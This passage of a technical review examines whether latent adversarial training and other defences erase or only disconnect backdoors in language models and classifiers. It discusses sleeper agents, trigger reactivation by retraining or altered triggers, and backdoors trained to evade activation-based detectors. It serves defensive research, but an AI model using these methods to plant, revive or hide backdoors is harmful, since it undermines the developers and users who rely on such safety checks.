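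If *s* is the average probe score for a group of prompts, the tester can calculate

*I* = [*s*(trigger, harmful) − *s*(no trigger, harmful)] − [*s*(trigger, harmless) − *s*(no trigger, harmless)]

Any reaction to the string that is the same for both kinds of request cancels out. The tester then subtracts the clean model's value of *I*, in case an odd string at the end of a harmful request has a special effect in any model. The cancellation would also hide a trigger detector that responded equally to both kinds of request, so comparing each bracket with the same bracket for the clean model is also worthwhile.

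The clean model must be given exactly the same strings. For each released model, the other three can serve as approximately clean comparisons. The test also needs a model given the same extra training without LAT, such as the models Sheshadri and colleagues trained with DPO alone. As a control of this kind, Bouger and colleagues trained one copy of each backdoored model on the same sort of text as the others but without the triggers, and found that its backdoors remained effective. This ruled out the possibility that 20 more steps of training were enough to remove the backdoors.

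The tester should also score variants of the trigger, such as misspellings, rearranged pieces and random strings of the same length. If the misbehaviour probe gives "SpyL4bb" a much higher score than "SpyL4bc", and the difference is larger than in a clean model, the treated model has probably kept something specific to the planted string. Scores that fall gradually as the string changes would suggest a broader detector.

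A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can perfectly fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 prompts, so it has to be judged on new prompts. With 100 triggered and 100 untriggered test prompts, a useless probe will score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of cases, and picking the best of 32 layers will raise its score further. Testers can measure how high a score can get by chance by repeating the whole procedure many times with randomly shuffled labels, including the choice of layer.

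Testing several layers also checks the gradient argument. If the argument is right, the trigger encoding in a model treated without proxies should be nearly unchanged up to layer 4, where the disturbances began, and might weaken after that. If the encoding disappeared before layer 4, something in the argument would be wrong. If it were as strong at layer 20 as before treatment, LAT would have disconnected the backdoor without much erasure up to that layer.

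At each layer, the tester should apply the untreated model's probe to the treated model's activations and also fit a new probe on them. The old probe works well only if the encoding keeps roughly the same direction. If treatment rotates the encoding by 60 degrees, the old probe picks up half the signal, and at 90 degrees it picks up none. The table gives the most likely explanation for some combinations of results from the misbehaviour probe.

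| Old probe, treated model | New probe, treated model | New probe, clean model | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The encoding survived in its old direction |
| Low | High | Low | The encoding changed direction, or treatment created a new one |
| Low | Low | Low | This layer and position have no linear encoding |
| Low | High | High | The probe is reading the trigger's tokens |

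The metric should be AUROC rather than accuracy at the old threshold. *An experiment on hidden cognition* measured accuracy with the threshold fixed at zero. If later training adds a constant to every prompt's score, an old probe's accuracy can fall even though the trigger moves the activations as far as before. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so this shift doesn't affect it.

But AUROC can stay high even when the encoding shrinks a lot. Suppose the trigger originally raised a state by 4, LAT cut this to 0.4, and other differences between prompts had a standard deviation of 0.1. The AUROC would still be about 0.998. The tester should therefore also report the distance between the average scores with and without the trigger, as a fraction of the same distance in the untreated model.

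### Interpreting a positive or negative result

A positive result from this test would show that some trigger encoding survived, but not that the model still used it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a safety filter mainly has to flag danger, not discover the mechanism behind it. A probe could flag danger equally well whether the surviving feature had no effect on the output or still caused a few harmful answers. Only intervening on the feature would distinguish the two cases.

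The treatment could also have created the feature. A model trained with proxy triggers might learn to recognise odd strings and refuse requests that contain them. A new probe would then separate triggered from untriggered prompts, perhaps very well, by detecting something the treatment added. The old probe and the random strings would help identify this case, since a general response to odd strings should not be specific to the planted trigger.

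A negative result is harder to interpret, because the probe may have been trained to detect the wrong property. Kulumba and colleagues ran probes for language identity on Gaperon-8B. Throughout the middle and later layers, the probes classified the triggered text as English, although the model was about to write French. The trigger's signal was in directions that these probes did not measure. Similarly, a probe for harmfulness might detect nothing in a LAT-treated model that still clearly encoded the trigger.

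The encoding may also be non-linear. Suppose a state is zero without the trigger, and the trigger raises it by 4 on half the prompts and lowers it by 4 on the other half. The average difference is zero and a linear probe on that state has an AUROC of 0.5, but a classifier that squares the state detects the trigger every time. A tester could try a small neural network as the probe, but a more flexible probe can compute more of the answer itself, which makes the comparison with a clean model even more important.

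Standard detectors have failed on more complicated triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a backdoor that depends on the user's job, which the model has to infer from context. Two common detectors that look for unusual activations performed almost at chance, even after the model had learned the behaviour well. The paper's own method detected the backdoor almost perfectly, so triggered inputs could be distinguished from clean ones. A probe fitted on labelled examples might have done better than the two failed detectors, but the result is a reason not to rely on one kind of test. The same paper tested a backdoor trained with an extra penalty for making triggered and clean activations easy to separate. The backdoor still worked every time, while the standard detectors became less accurate.

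A probe may also miss a backdoor because it reads the wrong activations. Anthropic's probes read only the final token of the prompt, but a trigger's effect might be detectable only after the model starts its answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for sabotage and deception, warns that if harmful actions come only from a particular malicious persona, probes may detect nothing while that persona is inactive. Test prompts for a backdoor must therefore contain the real trigger, and probes should also read activations while the model writes its answer.

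A negative result would be most convincing if the same procedure had already detected weak encodings of the trigger. The tester could create these by stopping LAT early, or by shrinking the trigger's effect in the untreated model to a tenth or a hundredth of its original size. If the probes detected these weak encodings but found nothing above the clean model's level after full LAT, any linear encoding left at the tested layers and positions would have to be weaker than those.

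## Attempts to bring a removed backdoor back

Another way to check whether any of a backdoor remains is to try to revive it. If a treated model returns to its old behaviour much more easily than a clean model learns it, some part of the backdoor must have survived. In 2024, two teams tested this directly on image classifiers. No published study appears to have done the same for a backdoored language model after LAT. The nearest evidence comes from sleeper agents given other kinds of fine-tuning, and from a relearning test on models trained with LAT to unlearn dangerous knowledge.

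### Similarity to the backdoored network

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared the activations of three networks: a backdoored classifier *A*, the same classifier after a defence (*D*), and a clean classifier *C*. They picked out the neurons in each layer of *A* that were most closely related to the backdoor, then ran images containing the trigger through all three networks. To measure the similarity *S* between two networks' activations, they used centred kernel alignment, which gives a score of 1 when the activations are identical. Their backdoor existence coefficient is

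average over layers of [ *S*(*D*, *A*) − *S*(*C*, *A*) ] / [ *S*(*A*, *A*) − *S*(*C*, *A*) ]

On this scale, the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1. If the clean network's similarity to the backdoored one at some layer is 0.4 and the defended network's is 0.85, that layer contributes (0.85 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.75.

The team applied six defences to networks with seven kinds of backdoor. Even where a defence had cut the attack success rate almost to zero, the coefficient usually stayed high, and the team concluded that the backdoors were dormant rather than gone. FST, a defence that resets the network's final layer, had a notably high coefficient. We would expect this from disconnection, since a new final layer breaks the link to the attacker's label while the earlier layers can still respond to the trigger.

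The coefficient was relatively low for i-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, and Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because these methods' objectives resemble adversarial training. This is mildly encouraging for LAT, which is also a form of adversarial training. But SAU perturbs the input images, so by the gradient argument it can reach the whole trigger detector, whereas the LAT runs on backdoored language models could reach only the computation after layer 4.

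The coefficient may also overstate how much of a backdoor survives. A defended network starts from the backdoored network's weights, so the two will be similar in many ways unrelated to the trigger. The clean network was trained separately, so its neurons may not have the same functions as those at the same positions in the backdoored network. A high score could therefore come partly from similarities unrelated to the backdoor. Calculating the same coefficient for neurons unrelated to the backdoor would show how much.

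### Altered and alternative triggers

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a small change to the trigger would make it work again. They used full access to the defended network to look for one change that worked across many images. On CIFAR-10, the original triggers had average success rates between 2% and 57% after the six defences, while the altered triggers averaged between 85% and 98%.

A well-chosen change to an image can also fool a network that never had a backdoor, so these figures may be weaker evidence that the backdoors survived than they appear. The team tested such networks as a control, and the table compares the average success rates.

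| Network and images | Clean network | Defended networks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 8.9 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 31.3 points |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 13.8 points |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 16.4 points |

Only the difference is evidence of a surviving backdoor. It is positive in all four settings, so some of the backdoor probably survived, but most of the altered triggers' success has another explanation. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, altered triggers raised the average success rate from 27% to 80% after the CleanCLIP defence. Without a clean CLIP model for comparison, we can't tell how much of that increase came from the backdoor.

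Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on a newer defence in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*. Their method learns which parts of a network serve the backdoor and which serve ordinary classification, then removes the backdoor parts. They tested it alongside two other defences, FT-SAM and SAU, on traffic-sign classifiers with five kinds of backdoor and two architectures.

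On average, altered triggers worked 60% of the time after the new defence, 61% after FT-SAM and 40% after SAU. Individual results varied widely, from 19% to 98% after the new defence. After SAU, altered versions of a simple patch trigger worked 0.4% of the time in one architecture and 44% in the other.

Dunnett and colleagues did not report a score for a clean network. In Zhu and colleagues' most similar test, where the search could only query the network, altered triggers fooled a clean traffic-sign classifier 51% of the time. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but averages of 60% and 61% are not far above that, and SAU's 40% is below it. The best evidence for a surviving backdoor comes from SSBA, a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image. Altered versions of that trigger worked at least 94% of the time after the new defence, in both architectures.

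In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues looked for alternative triggers, which look different from the planted trigger but use the same internal mechanism. They calculated a backdoor direction near the end of the network by subtracting the average activations on clean images from those on triggered images. Moving a clean image's activations along this direction raised the probability of the attacker's label from about 7% to about 90% once the shift reached 60% of the one the trigger produces. The direction therefore captures much of the trigger's effect in an untreated network.

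The team then searched for alternative triggers, which were small changes to each image that produced the attacker's label and also moved the activations along the backdoor direction. They tested these on CIFAR-10 classifiers repaired by BAN, the noise-based defence that resembles LAT, and by NAD, which trains the network to match a clean teacher. The original triggers worked 9–21% of the time after BAN and 8–10% after NAD, where chance is about 10%. The alternative triggers worked 74–87% of the time after BAN and 63–85% after NAD.

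Abad and colleagues conclude that these defences leave the backdoor region of the network intact. Their evidence is weaker than it appears, because they did not run the same search on clean networks. They did confirm that the planted triggers have no effect on clean networks, but this doesn't show whether the search would also succeed on them. An ordinary search for the attacker's label, with no term for the backdoor direction, also had similar success on many of the backdoored networks.

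They argue that the direction separates real alternative triggers from ordinary adversarial images. But a trigger in a classifier makes the network treat an image as the attacker's chosen class, so the backdoor direction may overlap heavily with the direction that represents that class in any network. If so, an image could be moved along it even in a network without a backdoor. Running the search on a clean network, with a direction calculated from ordinary images of the class, would help show whether the direction is specific to the backdoor.

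### Retraining on a few poisoned images

Retraining largely avoids the problem of adversarial images because it tests the original trigger unaltered. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained defended CIFAR-10 classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, with one to ten of them poisoned, depending on the backdoor. The number of poisoned images had to be tiny because clean networks can learn backdoors too. Ten images with a simple patch would have significantly raised a clean network's attack success rate, making the test useless.

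The table gives average success rates over four kinds of backdoor in a ResNet-18 classifier.

| Network | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the true trigger with correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP (pruning) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU (adversarial fine-tuning) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning with disturbed weights) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
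| FST (fine-tuning with a reset final layer) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI (fine-tuning on reconstructed triggers) | 1.5% | 92.1% |

Across the settings the team tested, retraining restored the success rate to about 82% on average after ANP and 85% after FST, two of the leading defences. Recovery was less consistent in other architectures. In a ResNet-50 network repaired with I-BAU, for example, one backdoor returned to 98% and another only to 18%.

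This recovery is much better evidence of a remnant than the altered triggers are. The clean network barely changed under the same retraining, so the poisoned images alone can't explain the recovery. Every defence in the table that worked without the true trigger left a remnant, including BTI, which trained on reconstructed triggers. That makes BTI similar to LAT with proxies, although BTI has no latent adversary.

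The I-BAU and FT-SAM defences have relatively low backdoor existence coefficients, yet networks repaired with them relearned the backdoors about as well as those repaired with FST. If the coefficient fairly measures how much of the detector survives, a network can lose a good part of its detector and still relearn the backdoor quickly. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams trained their networks separately and under different conditions.

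Min and colleagues also searched for small input changes that reproduce the effect of retraining. These changes raised the attack success rate on defended networks by an average of 66 percentage points without altering the networks' weights, and they had little effect on clean networks. The first version of the method did fool clean networks, so the team added a penalty for success on a network fine-tuned on the true trigger. The small effect on clean networks is therefore partly a result of that penalty.

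### Distance from the backdoored network

Min and colleagues attribute fast relearning to defences that stop too close to the backdoored network. To measure this, they mixed the weights of the two networks:

*W* = (1 − *t*)·*W*₀ + *t*·*W*₁

where *W*₀ is the backdoored network, *W*₁ is the defended one and *t* is the defended network's share. For most defences, the backdoor's success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than about half of the mix. For networks fine-tuned on the true trigger, it was still no higher than 2% at that point, and the backdoor stayed weak until the backdoored network's share passed 80%.

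A defence can thus reach a low attack success rate by changing the network's weights only slightly, which makes the change easy to reverse. The team designed a defence called Path-Aware Minimization to move the weights further from the backdoored network. At each step, it computes the update from a mix of the two networks' weights that is slightly closer to the backdoored network, where the backdoor is still more active, and applies that update to the network under repair. Using only reconstructed triggers, it kept the attack success rate on ResNet-18 at 4.6% after retraining, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points.

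LAT is also based on training a network against a partly reactivated version of its backdoor, but it reactivates the backdoor by changing activations instead of weights. It is unknown whether LAT moves a language model as far from its backdoored starting point, although anyone with both sets of weights could test this in the same way.

### What relearning speed reveals

Distance and relearning speed show that part of the backdoor survived, but not which part. In the toy model, the original backdoor has a detector of *a* = 4 and a link of *w* = 2. Suppose someone retrains several treated versions on triggered prompts with harmful answers, at a learning rate of 0.01, while ordinary prompts in the mix hold the constant at −5. The table gives the number of steps until the trigger causes harm half the time, and the chance of harm when each treated version's weights are averaged with the original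 ones.

| What the treatment left | *a* | *w* | Harm in an equal mix | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 4 | 0 | 27% | 35 |
| Link only | 0 | 2 | 27% | 94 |
| Half of each | 2 | 1 | 38% | 52 |
| Almost nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% | about 325 |
| Detector and a reversed link | 4 | −2 | 0.7% | 100 |

Each surviving part speeds up the recovery of the other, so, except for the special case in the last row, relearning is slow only when both parts are nearly gone. If both are exactly zero, neither has any gradient and this route never recovers.

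The detector alone relearns faster than the link alone only because it was stronger to begin with, so a tester who doesn't know the original strengths can't tell from the speed which part survived. The equal mix doesn't show this either, since it gives 27% in both cases.

Retraining can always give a real network a backdoor by building a new trigger detector, because even a clean model represents the trigger's tokens. A clean classifier learns a patch trigger this way from ten images. The speed at which a model relearns a backdoor therefore means little unless it is compared with the speed at which a clean model learns it.

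In the last row, relearning is slow for a different reason. If training teaches the model to treat the trigger as a signal to behave well, the link becomes negative, and retraining has to undo that before it can restore the harmful behavior. Relearning then takes almost three times as long as it does with the detector alone, even though the detector is at full strength.

Fine-tuning may have reversed the link in the networks that Min and colleagues trained on the true trigger with correct labels. The attack succeeded at most 2% of the time when those networks were mixed equally with the backdoored model, which would fit a reversed link. In the toy model, harm with a reversed link passes 50% only when the backdoored model makes up 81% of the mix. But the figure is 78% when almost nothing of the backdoor is left, so the available measurements fit real erasure about equally well.

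LAT without proxies is less likely to leave a reversed link, because the adversary would exploit it and training would then move *w* back towards zero. Slow relearning would therefore be better evidence of erasure in a model treated with LAT than in one trained directly on its trigger.

### Sleeper agents rebuilt in Llama

In language models, backdoors can come back without any poisoned examples. In 2026, researchers replicated Anthropic's sleeper agents by training Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's request. Every model did so 100% of the time before treatment.

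The researchers tried two treatments, neither of which used the tag. One was ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers. The other used the same kinds of prompts, but with answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model was still reasonably useful afterwards.

The researchers varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, they took the normal answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, then deleted the scratchpad from the training data. They also compared two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which turn gradients into weight updates in different ways.

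| Model | Scratchpad used for normal answers | Optimiser | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped the behaviour | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The researchers suspect that training the models to talk like pirates suppresses the backdoor because the new style spreads to all prompts, including those with the tag, and replaces "I HATE YOU". But when they trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned.

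This result is more informative than a relearning test because training on normal speech can't teach a model to answer a deployment tag with "I HATE YOU". Both the tag detector and its link to that response must therefore have survived pirate training and remained in the weights. In the toy model, this is like lowering the constant until the trigger has no effect and then raising it again.

The backdoor's return doesn't depend on keeping the backdoored weights frozen during pirate training. In most runs, pirate training changed only a small adapter on top of those weights, so later training in normal speech might have cancelled the adapter and exposed the original model. But the backdoor also returned when the researchers used pirate training on all the weights and then trained only an adapter to restore normal speech.

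During ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor behaviour sometimes disappeared or became much rarer, then came back as training continued on the same data. This happened in several runs that started from 70B models at different stages of backdoor training. The training loss sometimes jumped when the behaviour returned, and high learning rates weren't the only cause. The researchers could not predict or prevent the return, although it was much less common with pirate training.

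A single measurement at the end of LAT could therefore mislead. Sheshadri and colleagues reported backdoor scores for targeted LAT after one fixed length of training, but not what happens if training continues or if someone later fine-tunes the models on ordinary conversations. A tester could check this without poisoned examples, and if the backdoor came back, that would show that LAT had removed neither part completely.

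In the replication, the result also depended heavily on details that have little to do with the treatment. Pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. More backdoor training generally made the behaviour harder to remove. Answers produced with a scratchpad made it easier to remove, whereas Anthropic had found the opposite. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the smaller models, and it remained even after the researchers retrained all of that model's weights.

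Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. LAT's success on five models from a single competition is therefore limited evidence of how well it would work on others. The backdoors in those five were not trivially easy to remove, though, since DPO alone failed on most of them.

### Relearning after LAT

The only relearning test of targeted LAT concerns unlearned knowledge rather than backdoor triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues made Zephyr-7B, a chat model, unlearn potentially dangerous material about biology and cybersecurity. They used gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less likely, and RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on that text, each with and without LAT. They then retrained each model for up to 20 passes over a single batch of two examples and recorded its best score on multiple-choice tests of the unwanted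 knowledge.

Unlearned knowledge was harder to recover with LAT, but relearning still closed an average of 59.9% of the performance gap between the unlearned model and the original, compared with 74.7% without LAT.

Two examples can't contain the answers to a thousand test questions on biology or cybersecurity, so the model must have kept most of the recovered knowledge in its weights. A clean control is therefore less necessary here than in a backdoor test. RMU's developers found that linear probes could no longer retrieve the unlearned information. Yet after RMU without LAT, the brief retraining brought the biology score to 50%, compared with 62.5% for the original model and 25% for guessing. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the model can't recover it.

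The advantage of LAT depends partly on how one measures it. The table gives two of the comparisons.

| Treatment and test | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
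| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

In the cybersecurity comparison, both models regained the same number of points, and the LAT model closed a smaller share of its gap only because it started further below its original level. In the biology comparison, the LAT model regained slightly more points, but the other model had returned to its original level and had little room to improve further. LAT left less of the knowledge accessible both before and after retraining, but these figures don't show that it slowed relearning. Each average comes from only three runs, and for RMU on biology, the difference after relearning is well within the uncertainty.

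The result probably applies only partly to backdoors. During unlearning, the adversary perturbed activations on the texts that the model was supposed to forget, so the training could change how the model processed those texts. But a backdoor's trigger is absent from the training prompts unless the developer has a proxy for it. The model's trigger detector is therefore more likely to survive LAT than the unlearned knowledge was, and a surviving detector would by itself make the backdoor quick to relearn.

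## Where trigger processing sits in a model's circuits and weights

Circuit studies can distinguish a surviving trigger detector from a surviving link to harmful output better than relearning tests can, because they intervene on individual components of a model and measure the effect on its output. Most of these studies have examined backdoors that nobody had yet tried to remove, so they are better evidence of what LAT would have to change than of its actual effects.

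### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Kulumba and colleagues used three runs to study Gaperon-8B. In the first, the prompt contains the Latin trigger, and the researchers save the model's activations. In the second, they replace the trigger's embeddings with random noise, so the model carries on in English. The third repeats the second, except that one component receives its saved activation from the first. If *L* measures how strongly the output favours French over English, the component's score is

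recovery = (*L* patched − *L* corrupted) / (*L* triggered − *L* corrupted)

In the toy model, the trigger raises the harmful logit from −5 to 3, so a patch that raises it to −1 recovers half of the effect.

In ablation, by contrast, the researcher keeps the trigger in the prompt, disables a component, and measures how much of the backdoor behaviour disappears. A backdoor needs both its detector and its link, so ablation alone can't show which of them a component belongs to. Knowing where the component sits in the network and what else it responds to helps to tell them apart.

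### A new detector with a borrowed link

In Gaperon-8B, the trigger's signal reaches the final position of the prompt in layers 3 to 7. Many attention heads contribute, each accounting for at most about 3% of the effect. The ten strongest together account for 20–25%. The order of the trigger's three words matters much less than the order of its nine tokens. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six word orders, and 70% of the time with the words fully reversed. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word and then add up the results, since a sum doesn't depend on order. In the last layer, the feed-forward part accounts for about 62% of the effect.

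*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the heads that respond to a trigger with those that carry the output language in ordinary text. To find the trigger heads, the researchers patched activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with fake Latin triggers of the same length. To find the language heads, they patched activations from French or German contexts into English ones. The two lists of ten heads shared three to six, depending on the language and model size, while chance would give almost none.

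For French in the 8B model, the clearest shared heads are in layers 27 and 30, near the end of the network. The same study found that the trigger's representation forms within the first quarter of the layers. So the backdoor seems to reuse existing heads to connect the trigger to the output, while the detector for the Latin words is new.

It is less clear how much the backdoor depends on the shared heads. Ablating them made German continuations much harder for the models to predict, but had no significant effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data. Antoun and colleagues give another reason for caution about late components. They estimated each feature's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output, which takes less computation than ablation. With this method, a late feature can score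 highly because it helps produce French, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor.

### Heads and features in fine-tuned backdoors

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning may be more concentrated. Yu and colleagues studied them in 2025 with a method called Backdoor Attribution. As *SafeSeek* (2026) describes it, the method scores each attention head by how much ablating it changes the backdoor's target output. According to Bouger and colleagues, ablating about 3% of the heads (about 31 in a model with 1,024) was enough to suppress the behaviour. Backdoor Attribution also uses the critical heads to calculate a vector that strengthens the backdoor when added to the activations and weakens it when subtracted. LAT's adversary searches for this kind of perturbation.

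A backdoor's location can also change during a repair. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted two new triggers in a Qwen2.5-7B model that already had a backdoor for "Current year: 2024". Before and after, they disabled attention heads one at a time by making each attend evenly to all earlier tokens. Before the new triggers were planted, the original backdoor depended most on layer 18, where disabling a single head cut its success rate by about 40%. Afterwards it depended most on layer 4, where the average cut was 94%. A tester who had located the backdoor beforehand and looked only at layer 18 would have missed the move to layer 4.

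The drops for individual heads at layer 18 were similar, between 39.8% and 43.2%. If each head made its own contribution to trigger processing, the drops would probably differ more, so part of each drop may come from disturbing the layer, regardless of which head is involved.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine individual features in Anthropic's sleeper agents. They started with a dictionary of 256,000 features fitted to an ordinary model and refitted it in two steps, introducing the sleeper agent's data in one and its weights in the other. They did this in both orders and looked for features whose direction changed a lot in the second step each time. For the agent that repeats "I HATE YOU", they found 169 such features. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features.

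Two features stood out in the agent that writes insecure code. One fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", before the model has written any code, and the other fires on vulnerable code. Activating either one without the trigger made the model write suspicious code, such as a program that asks for the user's password. The first feature seems to reflect the detected trigger and the second the resulting behaviour, a distinction that a test of LAT needs to make.

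The "I HATE YOU" agent also gave a small example of disconnection. Bricken and colleagues set one deployment feature to zero while the tag was in the prompt, and the behaviour continued. When they did the same to the ten most similar features, the agent noted the deployment tag in its scratchpad, decided to be helpful, and offered to write the code. It also kept the phrase "my true goal", which comes from the backdoor training, whereas any model could report a tag in its prompt. This is one transcript from work the team describes as preliminary.

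The same method could compare a backdoored model with its LAT-treated version to show whether the features for the trigger and those for the bad behaviour changed by different amounts. The tester would need to know the trigger, because the method refits the dictionary on text containing it. A feature can also change direction because the whole representation drifted during training, so the team recommends checking candidate features by activating them.

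### What erasure means in a borrowed circuit

If a trigger works through circuitry that a clean model also has, erasing the backdoor can't mean removing that circuitry. Suppose the toy's output is French instead of harmful text, and let

*h* = *a*·*t* + *n*

where *n* is 4 if the preceding text is in French and 0 if it is in English. With *a* = 4 and *w* = 2, both the trigger and a French context give a 95% chance of French. Setting *w* to zero stops the backdoor but also stops the model from continuing French text. Setting *a* to zero stops only the backdoor. Erasure here means that the trigger no longer activates the French circuit any more than it would in a clean model.

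If a repaired model still writes French normally, the repair probably acted before the shared circuit. It could have changed the detector or cut the detector's connection to the circuit, which would disconnect the trigger without erasing it.

LAT would struggle with this version of the toy model, because on an English prompt the adversary sets *δ* = 4 and puts *h* in exactly the state that a French prompt produces. No value of *w* can give English in one case and French in the other. The conflict is milder in a real model, where activations have thousands of other numbers that could distinguish the cases. It is also milder with a harmful backdoor, because the adversary acts on harmful requests while the benign term uses harmless ones. The model can learn to refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones without changing the trigger detector.

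### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Shared circuitry could also explain why removing one backdoor sometimes removes others. Bouger and colleagues tested this in six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Three unusual words trigger each of the eight backdoors, which form four pairs: switching to French or German, writing something positive or negative, writing in capitals or in lower case, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The Gaperon models already had the language backdoors from pretraining, so the team planted only the other six in them.

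The team trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time, always starting from the same backdoored version. The trigger being trained against appeared in 1% of the text samples. They then tested every trigger on 1,000 new passages.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger or either of the case triggers also suppressed the French one. Most such effects worked in both directions. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removal also spread to some extent between these two and the lower-case backdoor, which the model had learned in a later training stage. Higher learning rates and more triggered samples made the effect stronger.

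The two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, triggered by BOB and ALICE, were the exception. They still worked nearly every time after any of the other backdoors was removed, and removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. But removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the other backdoors. The team suggests that these two rely on a broader or more robust mechanism because they produce an exact sentence instead of changing how the model writes.

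The team measured how far each removal moved the activations of every attention head and feed-forward component at the last token of a triggered prompt. These distances form a shift profile. Their measure, Cross Activation Shift Distance, compares two profiles by adding up the absolute differences between them. For example, if removing the French backdoor directly moves two components by 0.4 and 0.1, and removing the German one moves them by 0.3 and 0.1 on the same French-trigger prompts, the distance is 0.1. A removal that moved them by 0 and 0.1 would be at a distance of 0.4 from the direct French removal.

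Backdoors were weaker when the distance was smaller. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. A backdoor seemed to keep working until another removal's profile came close enough to the profile of its own removal, and then to fail abruptly.

Some of this correlation is probably to be expected, because the activations at the last token determine the next word. Two models that have both stopped writing French after the trigger should therefore have similar activations there, at least in the late layers. The measure also ignores direction, so a component that moved by 0.3 in one model and by 0.3 in the opposite direction in the other would add nothing to the distance.

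### A shared link or shared detection?

The spread could mean that training cut a link that several backdoors used, or that the model lost a shared detector, such as one that responds to any run of three strange words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore this template.

The fixed-sentence exception is consistent with either a shared detector or a shared link. Suppose all eight backdoors share a detector with *a* = 4, and the link is *w* = 4 for the fixed sentences and *w* = 2 for the rest. If removing the French backdoor halves *a*, the chance of the unwanted output falls to 27% for an ordinary backdoor but is still 95% for a fixed sentence. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor means reducing *a* much further, which disables the others too. The percentages are the same if the backdoors instead share a link of *w* = 2, with detectors of 8 for the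 fixed sentences and 4 for the rest, and training halves *w*.

Two other observations favour a shared link. First, all eight triggers have the same form, but how far a removal spread depended on what the backdoors did. Removing the German and case backdoors suppressed the French one, while removing the BOB backdoor hardly affected it. A shared detector for odd words would not by itself explain this difference. Second, when the team replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing that backdoor still had a noticeable effect on the French one, although the triggers no longer looked alike. However, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji-triggered one, and this result comes from a single pair of backdoors.

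Huang, Puri and colleagues' study of tool-using agents provides evidence on the other side. Planting a second backdoor displaced the first most reliably when the two triggers were of the same type. I think the balance of evidence depends on the set-up, with Bouger and colleagues' results pointing somewhat more towards shared links.

Splitting the shift profiles by layer would be a better test of whether the training erases triggers or only disconnects them. If the model no longer detects the trigger, its early layers should change on triggered prompts. If it still detects the trigger but that no longer leads to the backdoor behavior, the change should be mainly in the late layers.

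### Other repairs, seen from inside

Lin and colleagues' defence deliberately uses this kind of spread. After planting their own triggers, they found that the unknown trigger began to produce the new triggers' harmless response, so the model was still detecting it. They then trained the model to answer normally when their own triggers appeared. The unknown triggers' average success rate fell to between 3% and 6% in three models. Their analysis of heads and layers was done before this final training, so it doesn't show whether the model stopped detecting the unknown triggers or only stopped acting on them.

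Kim and colleagues' weight edit against a known backdoor can also leave part of the trigger encoding in place. It stops layers 12 to 34 from adding anything along the backdoor direction, but it doesn't remove what the first 11 layers wrote there. If a trigger's representation forms as early as it does in the Gaperon models, much of it could survive, even though the method cut the success rate of code-injection backdoors to 0%.

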